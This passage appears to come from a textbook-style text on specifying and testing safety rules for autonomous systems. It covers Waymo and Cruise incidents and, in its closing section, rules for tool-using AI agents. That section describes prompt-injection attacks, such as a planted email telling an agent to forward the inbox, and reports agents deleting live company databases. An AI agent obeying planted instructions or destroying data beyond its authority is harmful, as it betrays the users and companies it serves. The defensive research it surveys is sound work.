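Such a procedure can fail suddenly. Suppose 500 cars share five remote workers, and each worker takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together the workers can answer 600 requests an hour. If each car makes one request per hour of driving, they receive about 500 an hour and the wait is short. If a power cut doubles each car's rate to two, the workers can't keep up. The queue grows until about 200 of the 500 cars are standing still. It then levels off, because the 300 cars still driving make 600 requests an hour, which the workers can just handle. Each stopped car waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

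The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection can't join the queue at all. Axios warns that hundreds of driverless taxis could stop at once in an earthquake, flood or fire. During the power cut, some of the stopped taxis also blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

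City officials asked residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo suspended its service. The company directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. This was a fallback for the whole fleet, based on information that no single car could have collected. Even this response depends on how many cars have to park, because kerb space is limited.

Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. If the cars request confirmation less often, the queue of requests will be shorter, but they will also cross more junctions without a human check. Waymo doesn't report how often those checks changed a car's decision, so outsiders can't judge the change.

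Fleet developers should therefore consider each fallback once for a single vehicle and once for all the vehicles that the same event could affect. Power cuts, storms and faulty software updates affect many vehicles at once. The second analysis needs extra variables, such as the number of vehicles already stopped nearby and of people available to help.

### Choosing between fallbacks

Every fallback relies on assumptions about the surroundings or about other people.

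| Fallback | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system can safely stay where it is. | A car stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is present, ready and able to take control. | The danger is sudden, or the person hasn't been following events. |
| Ask a remote person for help | There is a connection, a free worker and time to wait. | The network fails, many systems ask at once, or harm is seconds away. |
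| Continue with care | The system understands enough, and slowing down reduces the danger. | There is an undetected person under the car, or deep water ahead. |

A human may understand what the system doesn't, but handing over control can take time. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. At 30 m/s, a typical motorway speed, the car travels about a kilometre in that time.

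People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom use. Handovers tend to come in difficult or unusual situations, when those skills matter most. Someone who misunderstands what the system is doing may also override it when it is behaving safely.

Remote help can replace a driver in the car, but it takes time. The Cruise car's first stop was far too short for anyone to give advice. Cruise's filing mentions interview notes in which one remote worker recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview these workers to check the notes. If the notes are accurate, the car was being watched by people who could have warned against moving, but the rule didn't require it to wait for them.

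Combining fallbacks usually makes sense. A car might slow down, stop where it blocks as little as possible, and then ask for help. The checklist question about inputs that never arrive applies to human replies too, so the developers must also specify what the car does if nobody answers. Waiting indefinitely may be acceptable in a car park, but not at a junction that ambulances need.

### Forbidden or permitted by default

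Developers still need a rule for circumstances that no other rule covers. This can be *default prohibition*, where the system may do only what another rule permits, or *default permission*, where it may do anything that no other rule forbids.

Default prohibition is more cautious for many actions. An office robot that meets something strange usually does little harm by standing still. But default prohibition amounts to choosing inaction, which is sometimes dangerous, as with the train doors in a fire or a drone that hovers until it runs out of power.

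Default permission keeps a system useful when most unlisted circumstances are harmless. But it requires developers to anticipate and forbid every harmful action, which they can't do in an open environment.

The choice depends partly on how the two possible losses compare, as it did for the robot that was unsure whether to stop. If a needless stop is again a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 1,000, permitting the action is better only if it is harmful in fewer than one in 1,001 unlisted circumstances. If many vehicles stop together and block the streets, so that each needless stop is a loss of 50, the limit rises to one in 21. Nobody can reliably measure the share of unlisted circumstances in which the action is harmful, but the calculation still shows how confident developers would need to be before permitting it.

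It seems best to set the default separately for each action. For the office robot, developers could permit slowing down and sounding a warning in any unlisted circumstance, since these actions rarely hurt anyone. They could forbid speeding up or pushing an object aside unless a rule allows it. If acting and doing nothing could both be dangerous, as with the train doors, they need to choose a specific fallback instead of relying on either default.

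Neither default would have made a difference in the two San Francisco cases, because a default takes effect only when no rule matches. Cruise's software applied its rule for side impacts, and Waymo's applied its rule for dark traffic lights. An unforeseen circumstance can easily match a rule written for a familiar one.

The conditions in the ordinary rules therefore need just as much care. Consider two rules for a car that has been in a collision:

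- Pull over unless the system detects a person under the car.
- Pull over only if the system has confirmed that nobody is under the car.

With perfect sensors, these rules would have the same effect. In the Cruise crash, the system didn't detect the woman under the car, so the first rule would have let the car move and the second would have kept it still. The second rule is safer for an action that could kill someone, but the car needs a way to confirm that the space is clear, such as a camera underneath or a person who can look. Without one, the car will stay stopped and block a lane even if it has only hit a traffic cone.

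## Testing whether the rules are correct

Rules that are complete and consistent can still require the wrong behaviour, and a system can fail to follow good rules. Engineers check for these faults separately. *Verification* checks whether a system follows its rules, and *validation* checks whether the rules require the right behaviour. MCAS on the Lion Air flight would have passed verification but failed validation, because it followed a rule that relied on a single sensor. If a delivery robot has a sound rule about stopping but worn brakes, verification would expose the problem.

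Developers usually argue that a system is safe because it meets its requirements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments, note that developers must also justify the inference from meeting the requirements to being safe. Unless the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, even a perfect test record supports only the claim that the system meets them as written. Hawkins and colleagues therefore have developers validate the hazardous scenarios and safety requirements when they write them, and leave verification to a later stage.

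### Checking the rules against outside evidence

The simplest check is independent review. A person who didn't write the rules judges each row of the context table without seeing the developers' answers, then discusses every difference with the developers. This can reveal wrong judgements and unstated assumptions, but not mistakes that both sides share.

The way reviewers read also affects how many faults they find. In a 1995 experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students search requirements documents for faults. Teams whose members each looked for a particular class of fault found more than teams with a general checklist, and the checklist was no better than reading without a method. Meeting to combine the results didn't help overall, because teams lost about as many faults as they added. The participants were students, and a fault in a document is easier to recognise than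 a poor judgement about risk. Still, the result suggests giving each reviewer a specific job, such as challenging every "not hazardous", and collecting the answers before anyone meets.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a *counter-case*, an argument that the claim is false. They distinguish objections to the claim itself from objections to the evidence for it. For a pump, evidence that the two-hour limit harms some wearers would be a reason to believe the rule is wrong, while learning that the reviewer had helped write the rule would only be a reason to trust the review less.

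Reviewers should be wary of treating agreement between documents as proof that the rules are correct. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, compared its objectives for autonomous systems with other published guidance and applied them in several projects. It still doesn't regard them as "proven through use", and says they have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

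Simulation lets reviewers judge the system's behaviour instead of the text of its rules. A doctor who approves the rule "restart the insulin after two hours" may object after seeing a simulated night in which glucose is still falling when the pump restarts. But a simulation contains only what its makers put in. Boeing's simulator tests of a false MCAS activation used a smaller stabiliser movement than the final design allowed and left out the other warnings that a false sensor reading sets off. The people who rated the danger therefore saw a milder fault than the Lion Air crew faced. Developers should show reviewers the worst version of each circumstance.

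Field data can reveal circumstances that nobody thought to simulate. Developers can replay recorded situations and compare the action the rules require with what experienced people did. They then have to explain each difference, which may come from a wrong rule, a missing variable or a human mistake. Common practice is a poor standard in itself, because a developer who copied drivers in Austin, Texas, might conclude that passing a stopped school bus is normal. The school district there mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations in the months after August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

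Developers can consult the people who will bear the risk. These people may know of harms missing from the hazard list, and they can say which harms they consider worse. But their answers depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in 2016, participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs. A developer who surveyed only future passengers could therefore arrive at a different rule from one who also surveyed pedestrians.

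### Disagreement about how safe is safe enough

Sometimes consultation shows that there is no agreed answer. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in a consultation that began in December 2020 how safe a self-driving car must be. They offered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
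- safer overall than the average human driver.

No option won a majority. The choice matters in practice because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose human drivers cause ten serious crashes per 100 million kilometres on average, while competent and careful ones cause six. A self-driving car that causes eight, some through its own fault, would meet the third standard but not the first or second.

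All three options compare the car with a human driver. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this may not be an effective way to judge safety, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system. Someone also has to weigh the new risks that autonomy introduces against the old ones it removes. For example, a car might prevent many ordinary crashes but occasionally cause one that no human driver would.

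The commissions concluded in 2022 that the decision was political and recommended that ministers set the standard. Parliament then wrote a version of the first option into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Engineers can measure whether a car meets such a standard, but not whether Parliament chose the right one.

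### Testing both sides of each boundary

Once people have accepted a context table, each row can be used to test whether the system follows its rules. The number of tests passed can be misleading. Opening the train doors was forbidden in ten of Thomas's sixteen circumstances, required in five and neither in one. A controller that never opened the doors would pass eleven of the sixteen tests, and one that always opened them would pass six.

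Testers can prevent this by pairing circumstances that differ in a single fact, where that fact changes the right action. The sixteen circumstances form 32 pairs that differ in one fact, and in eight of these a ban becomes a duty. Motion makes the difference in five pairs, the emergency in two and alignment with the platform in one. Here is an example of each:

| What stays the same | Doors must stay closed if | Doors must open if |
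|---|---|---|
| Emergency, aligned, doorway clear | The train is moving | The train has stopped |
| Stopped, not aligned, doorway clear | There is no emergency | There is an emergency |
| Stopped, no emergency, person in doorway | The train is not aligned | The train is aligned |

The controller passes a pair only if it gets both sides right, so a controller that always opens or never opens scores zero out of eight. Engineers can also use the failed pairs to find the cause. If the controller fails only the third pair, they should look at how it uses alignment.

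The same method works for thresholds. If the pump must stop insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, testers can enter readings of 69 and 70 into its software. They can test the two-hour limit at 119 and 121 minutes. A real sensor's measurement errors would obscure such a small difference in glucose, so tests of the whole pump need values further apart, such as 55 and 85.

Testers should also repeat each pair of tests while varying the facts that the two tests share. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed by Waymo, describes a defect that appeared on faster roads. After detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, a car might slow down but not stop. The car could have passed tests with and without flooding on a slow street. Better detection alone wouldn't have fixed the defect, because the car had already detected the water.

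Paired tests inherit any mistakes in the table. If Thomas had wrongly judged that the doors should open away from a platform, a controller that did so would pass.

### How many trials are enough

One run may be enough to test a decision rule in software, because the same inputs should produce the same output. A complete system with sensors, motors and people around it can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so it needs many trials.

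If the system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 trials with no failures, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would have less than about a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent, and testers would need about 4,740 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1 per cent. If the developers repair the fault instead, the earlier trials were, strictly speaking, of a different system.

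The result applies to the mixture of circumstances in the trials. To establish the same limit separately for each of sixteen circumstances, testers need 48,000 trials (16 × 3,000). Each limit still has a 5 per cent chance of error. To be 95 per cent confident that all sixteen limits hold at once, testers need about 5,770 trials per circumstance, or some 92,000 in total, by a cautious calculation.

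Reporting one average to save this effort can hide a dangerous circumstance. Suppose 48,000 trials, spread equally over the sixteen circumstances, produce 48 failures. The average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but if all 48 failures occurred in the same circumstance, the rate there is 1.6 per cent.

Random testing can miss failures that occur in rare circumstances. If a system always fails in a circumstance that comes up once in 1,000 trials, but works otherwise, its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If testers take 3,000 trials at random from ordinary use, there is a 5 per cent chance that the circumstance never comes up and the system passes every trial. Testers should therefore set up rare circumstances on purpose.

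Trials must also be independent of one another. Three thousand runs past the same chair in the same light provide little information about how the system will handle a glass door at dusk. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes the data that developers use for training and testing from *verification data*, which people independent of the development team can use. Without this separation, developers may adjust the system until it passes the particular cases they know.

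Trials alone are usually an impractical way to test limits on severe accidents. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues give an example in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. By the calculation above, testers would need about three million hours without an accident, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars 300 days at ten hours a day. Leahy and colleagues point out that the public would meanwhile be sharing the road with unverified cars. Developers therefore split the target into linked requirements that they can test separately, as with the delivery robot's collision limit.

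### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis show that a system can perform well on average and still fail in one circumstance. The company says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Yet its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its left side when children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and stay stopped.

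On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

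*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's own account. The first known event in that account was also on 22 September, when field monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers traced the problem in October while analysing an increase in such events.

The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that was waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive off to clear the road. The decision can be set out as a context table:

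| Are the bus's stop signals on? | Does the car judge that it is in the way? | Right action | Affected software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stay stopped | Stays stopped |
| Yes | Yes | Stay stopped | May drive on |
| No | No | Drive on if clear | Drives on if clear |
| No | Yes | Make way | Makes way |

The fault is in the second row, so testers who compared only the first and third rows would have missed it. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only after the new release, although the feature was older. The new predictions evidently put cars in a circumstance where the existing priorities gave the wrong answer. Developers who change one component therefore need to retest rules they haven't changed.

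Waymo changed the priorities so that making way no longer outranked staying stopped for a school bus. It installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may not yet have had the new software. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating at school travel times. Four days after the letter, NHTSA's head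 of defect investigations asked the company whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district was still asking Waymo to suspend operations at those times. That is five more violations in about five school weeks, allowing for holidays. The rate seems to have fallen, but with numbers this small, a fleet that hadn't improved would still have had five or fewer violations about a quarter of the time.

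The new priorities were not enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect, and said that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in Waymo's first known event.

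### Rule, perception or execution

According to the recall report, the car wrongly predicted that it was in the way, and its rules then gave that prediction too much weight. Fixing only the predictions would have left the wrong priority in place the next time a prediction was wrong. It was therefore sensible for Waymo to fix the priority, but this could prevent only incidents that the wrong priority caused.

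Other violations appear to have had different causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine incidents from May 2025 onwards, and any that happened before the new release need another explanation. NewsNation describes videos in which cars didn't stop for the bus at all, or passed its first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus. Those cars may have detected the signals too late, but it isn't possible to tell from the videos whether the fault lay in perception or in a rule.

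The clearest failure of perception involved a remote human worker. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car asked a worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Investigators had not yet determined the probable cause, but a better ranking of the car's rules could hardly have helped once the car had accepted that answer.

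Developers should also test such a procedure by showing remote workers pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the signals are on. A wrong "yes" makes the car wait briefly, but a wrong "no" can kill a child, so developers could keep the car stopped whenever its own cameras contradict the reply.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the brakes or steering failed to carry out a decision, so execution is the least likely source of the fault. In the recalled defect, the car followed the priorities in its software but broke the traffic law that those priorities should have implemented, so whether it "followed its rules" depends on which rules are meant. Testing the car only against its software's design could therefore miss a defect that testing it against the law would reveal.

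The case also shows why the standard of comparison matters, because a car could pass school buses improperly less often than human drivers do and still break a law that forbids it entirely. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before deciding on the recall.

### Monitoring assumptions and revising the tables

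Tests before release depend on assumptions that may later become false. The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues covers work before a system enters service and leaves safety management in operation to other processes. Developers therefore have to plan separately how they will check their assumptions in use. For each one, they can record what to measure and which judgement depends on it:

| Assumption | What to measure | What depends on it |
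|---|---|---|
| The delivery robot meets no more than 20 objects an hour | Objects encountered per hour | The limit on missed objects |
| Remote workers recognise active school bus signals | Their answers, compared with recorded video | Permission to drive on after a "no" |
| A car waiting for a loading bus seldom judges itself to be in the way | How often it makes that judgement | The priority between waiting and making way |

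The third measurement might have exposed Waymo's problem before a car drove past a bus. Suppose a fleet normally makes such a judgement twice a week and, after an update, makes it seven times in one week. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, seven or more would occur in fewer than one week in 200. That is a good reason to investigate the update. One case should be enough to prompt an investigation when the event is as serious as passing a bus beside a child.

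A monitor can detect that an assumption has failed, but someone still has to decide how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that no longer brakes as sharply as required, which could brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. They also want better ways to tell whether a system has left its intended conditions or the description of those conditions is wrong. In the first case the system needs a fallback, and in the second the developers have to correct the description.

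When an incident occurs, the developers should first find the row in the context table that matches the real circumstance. If no row matches, they need to add a new variable or value. If the row exists but its judgement is wrong, they should correct the judgement and every rule that depends on it. If the judgement is right, they can compare the rule with the row, then the system's belief with the real state, and finally the system's command with what the machine did.

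Waymo later worked with the Austin school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns in various conditions, according to The Independent. The data could show that "signals on" is too coarse a value. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) also distinguished buses that were starting to extend the stop arm from those that were loading or had almost finished. Each stage could be a separate row with its own paired test.

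A repair can also make a neighbouring row wrong. For example, a car that now stays stopped for a school bus regardless of what is behind it may block an ambulance. The developers would have to judge that circumstance too, and perhaps add an option such as pulling to the side without passing the bus. They should then repeat all the paired tests, including those the old software passed.

Checking whether the repair worked also requires knowing how often the circumstance arises. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Three thousand encounters without a violation would support an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the violation rate, if the encounters were independent and covered the relevant conditions. Without a count of encounters, a month with no citations can't support such an estimate.

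## Specifying what AI agents may do with tools

The controller for the train doors has four commands, but an AI agent can have an unlimited number because it acts by calling *tools*, which are functions that let it send a message, edit a file or run a command on a computer. The agent is a language model that uses the result of each call to choose the next one, until it judges the task finished.

Developers can easily limit some tools. For example, a tool for sending money takes a recipient and an amount, and a rule can restrict both. A tool that runs any program the model writes is much harder to limit, because the program could organize files or withdraw all the money from a bank account. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that simple checks can't establish whether such a program does what the user wants. They disabled the general Python tool for every agent in their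 main tests.

The relevant circumstances are different too. The door controller needs physical facts, such as whether the train is moving. An agent also needs to know who asked for an action, what they authorised and whose system it would affect. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example that the same command to delete an email may be right or wrong depending on what the email contains, why the user wants it deleted and whether the account is for work.

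An agent also reads text from people who have no authority over it. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of them may contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Rules against it still need to let the agent follow instructions in an email when the user asks it to. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. That request gives Alice's email some of the user's authority, but doesn't extend it to other emails.

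### Deleting a database

Tiffany and colleagues note that agents have already deleted databases that companies were using. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free up space on a company's server, and the agent finds a large database. Three facts matter: whether the owner has authorised its deletion, whether it is live (in use by customers or other programs), and whether a backup exists.

Two plausible instructions lead to different behaviour. Here, "be helpful" means finishing the job with as few interruptions as possible, without breaking anything in use that the owner hasn't agreed to delete. "Be careful" means asking before any deletion that is unauthorised, disruptive or hard to undo. The last column gives one reasonable set of rules.

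| Authorised? | Live? | Backup? | "Be helpful" | "Be careful" | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete | Ask | Ask whether the owner knows it is live |
| Yes | Yes | No | Delete | Ask | Ask, and offer to make a backup |
| Yes | No | Yes | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | No | No | Delete | Ask | Make a backup, then delete |
| No | Yes | Yes | Leave | Leave | Leave |
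| No | Yes | No | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| No | No | Yes | Delete | Ask | Leave, and ask the owner |
| No | No | No | Delete | Ask | Leave, and ask the owner |

The two instructions agree in only three of the eight rows, so a developer who tells an agent to be both helpful and careful leaves the model to decide what to do in the other five.

The rule for the fourth row adds the option of backing up the database, which moves it into the third row, where deletion is safe. But copying customer data to another machine may need its own permission, so the developers would have to judge that action as well.

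The first row shows that "authorised" is too coarse. Asking the owner to confirm wastes time if they wrote "Delete the customer database, we close tonight", but it could save the company if they asked the agent to delete "the old copy" and named the live database by mistake. Tiffany and colleagues accept that their own software wouldn't catch such a mistake, because the deletion is what the user asked for. They say the need for confirmation depends on how irreversible the deletion is and how much risk the user tolerates, and you can't tell either from the request alone.

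The agent may also not know the answers. If each fact can also be "unknown", the eight circumstances become 27. A cautious developer can reduce them to eight again by treating every unknown as the worse value. For example, a database counts as live until the agent has confirmed that nothing uses it. The agent then needs a way to confirm each fact. A file named "backup" is weak evidence of a working backup until somebody has restored data from it.

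### Deriving an agent's rules from its hazards

Developers can use STPA, the hazard analysis used for the train door tables, to find the facts that matter for an agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change an event and send an email.

In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees, but the agent's email to colleagues reveals the treatment. Every tool worked as designed, and the user had approved the move.

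Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected. They ask what each person values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value timely news, so another loss is a delay in telling them about a change. From these losses the researchers derive two requirements, which they then make precise enough for software to check:

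- Event details are private from anyone not attending the event, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

One approach sorts sequences of tool calls into four groups: those the software blocks, those it requires, those it allows without confirmation, and those it allows only if the user confirms. The last group is meant to stay small, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

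The sorting can itself produce contradictions. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a conservative option, blocking every email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent must list the events to find a clash, and if it then moves a meeting, the second requirement obliges it to send emails that this rule forbids. Developers could drop the requirement or use one of the article's milder options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

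To check the approach, the researchers built a logical model of the tools and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences. These are early results about a model of an agent, and they depend on correct labels. If somebody labels the treatment as public, the software will let it through. Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply these labels, including an "unsure" label that prompts a question to the user.

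They limit their method to agents with one job, because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also concerns a specialised tool, the AI-assisted hazard analysis described earlier, and uses STPA to derive a written constitution for it. The constitution has 21 principles about the analysis and eight about the machinery around it. Each principle is linked to the place in the code where it is enforced, so a reviewer can trace it back to a hazard and forward to a check.

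### Rules over tool calls

One way to enforce such rules is to put ordinary software between the model and its tools. The software checks each call and allows or blocks it, whatever the model's reasons for making it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as an event, a condition and a response. For example, the software asks the user before a bank transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. The software can also stop, carry out a set action, or have the model reconsider.

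They tested their rules on a simulated household robot with SafeAgentBench, a benchmark that pairs dangerous instructions with safe ones. One dangerous instruction is to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop, and its safe counterpart is to pour it onto a houseplant. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the kind of danger. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe instructions fell from 59 to 54 per cent.

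The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same dangers they tested. Even without rules, the robot failed four in ten safe tasks, so it may have failed to carry out some dangerous instructions for lack of skill. The two averages also don't show how often it passed both halves of a pair, by watering the plant and keeping the laptop dry.

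The pouring rule lets the robot pour only onto listed objects, so it won't water a plant that nobody listed. Language models wrote worse rules. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o1 model to turn "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule, the model's rule banned pouring altogether. For agents that run code, a generated rule protected only the sensitive files in its examples, not similar ones.

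Overall, o1's rules for the robot had a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. Nearly everything they blocked was dangerous, but they missed 29 per cent of the dangerous cases. (The article also gives 96 per cent as the share of dangerous cases blocked, which contradicts the figure for recall.)

Hand-written rules can also be too broad. By the article's counts, the rules for code agents flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of them run after inspecting them and finding no harm. Each of those 58 flags would have needlessly interrupted a real user.

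### Writing a new policy for each task

Fixed rules work poorly for an assistant that may be asked to do almost anything. It should send money if the user asks it to refund somebody, but not if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes preparing a separate policy for each purpose the developers expect. Tsai and Bagdasarian instead have a language model write a policy when the request arrives. The model receives the request and other information the developers trust, but not the contents of emails, so an attacker's email can't change the policy.

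They compared this with two fixed policies on 20 office tasks of their own design, and averaged five trials of each:

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding of emails? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: nothing that makes changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is from a test with a planted email requesting all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With a policy for each task, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The task-specific policies were about as useful as the permissive one and blocked an attack that it allowed, though one planted email is a small test.

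One of their sample policies shows how a rule can miss its purpose. The user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the policy permits only replies with "urgent" in the subject line. It would block a reply to "Server down", and even one to "URGENT", because the check is case-sensitive.

A policy that the model writes at the start may also lack facts that emerge later. The agent with Alice's to-do list learns which tools it needs only when it opens her email. Shi and colleagues let a language model propose changes to the policy as the task proceeds. Under default prohibition, the system blocks any call that matches no rule. A logic solver compares each new version of the policy with the old one. A version that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but somebody has to approve any version that adds them.

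The overview leaves a gap between these two cases. It calls a change an expansion if the new set of permitted calls is strictly larger, and a narrowing otherwise. Replacing permission to email Alice with permission to email a stranger makes the set neither larger nor smaller. The promise that an agent never gains permissions unnoticed holds only if the solver sends such swaps for approval too.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on another benchmark from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Those figures assume a user who approves every request for more permissions. With careful human review, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6 per cent of changes needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment,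 notes that the guarantees depend on whether people have written correct and complete policies. Progent includes a tool that checks for overlapping conditions, but such tools cannot determine whether a permission is wise.

### What the policies miss

Tiffany and colleagues, most of them at Google, use a stricter test. They assume that an attacker already controls the agent, then check whether the policy would allow *any* sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Like STPA's worst-case rule, the test ignores the chance that the model would resist, so their results are not comparable with Progent's.

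Sapien policies take account of what the agent has already done. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender in that list, and only the amount listed. A simple list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anyone.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a list of permitted tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
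|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools. Its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, so a list of allowed tools doesn't stop them, and even the detailed policies left about a third of the attacks possible. The policies reduced task completion only slightly. In 80 runs of a smaller set of Toolathlon tasks, agents completed 43 with Sapien and 45 without it.

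More than 80 per cent of the remaining attacks depended on meaning. In one attack on Toolathlon, the attacker tries to make an agent compiling interview feedback report a rejected candidate as a "strong hire". A policy can specify which file the agent writes, but an exact rule can't determine whether the summary is true. Sapien can use another language model to check the summary, but an attacker may deceive that model too.

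Policies also fail when the request is vague. "Handle my inbox" permits a great deal, and "Reply to Bob" permits a reply to either Bob when there are two. Other policies fail because they are too literal. One policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had called it, but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the agent couldn't complete the booking.

A policy over tool calls also can't prevent harm from what the agent says to its user, since an answer isn't a tool call. Shi and colleagues add that their method doesn't cover agents that click on a screen. A click command specifies a position, and its result depends on which button is there.

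### Written behaviour documents

AI companies also publish documents that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave, the best known being OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, while the constitution mostly relies on the model's judgement rather than fixed rules. The companies use these documents in training, which influences which tool calls a model makes, whereas a policy engine only checks a call after the model has made it.

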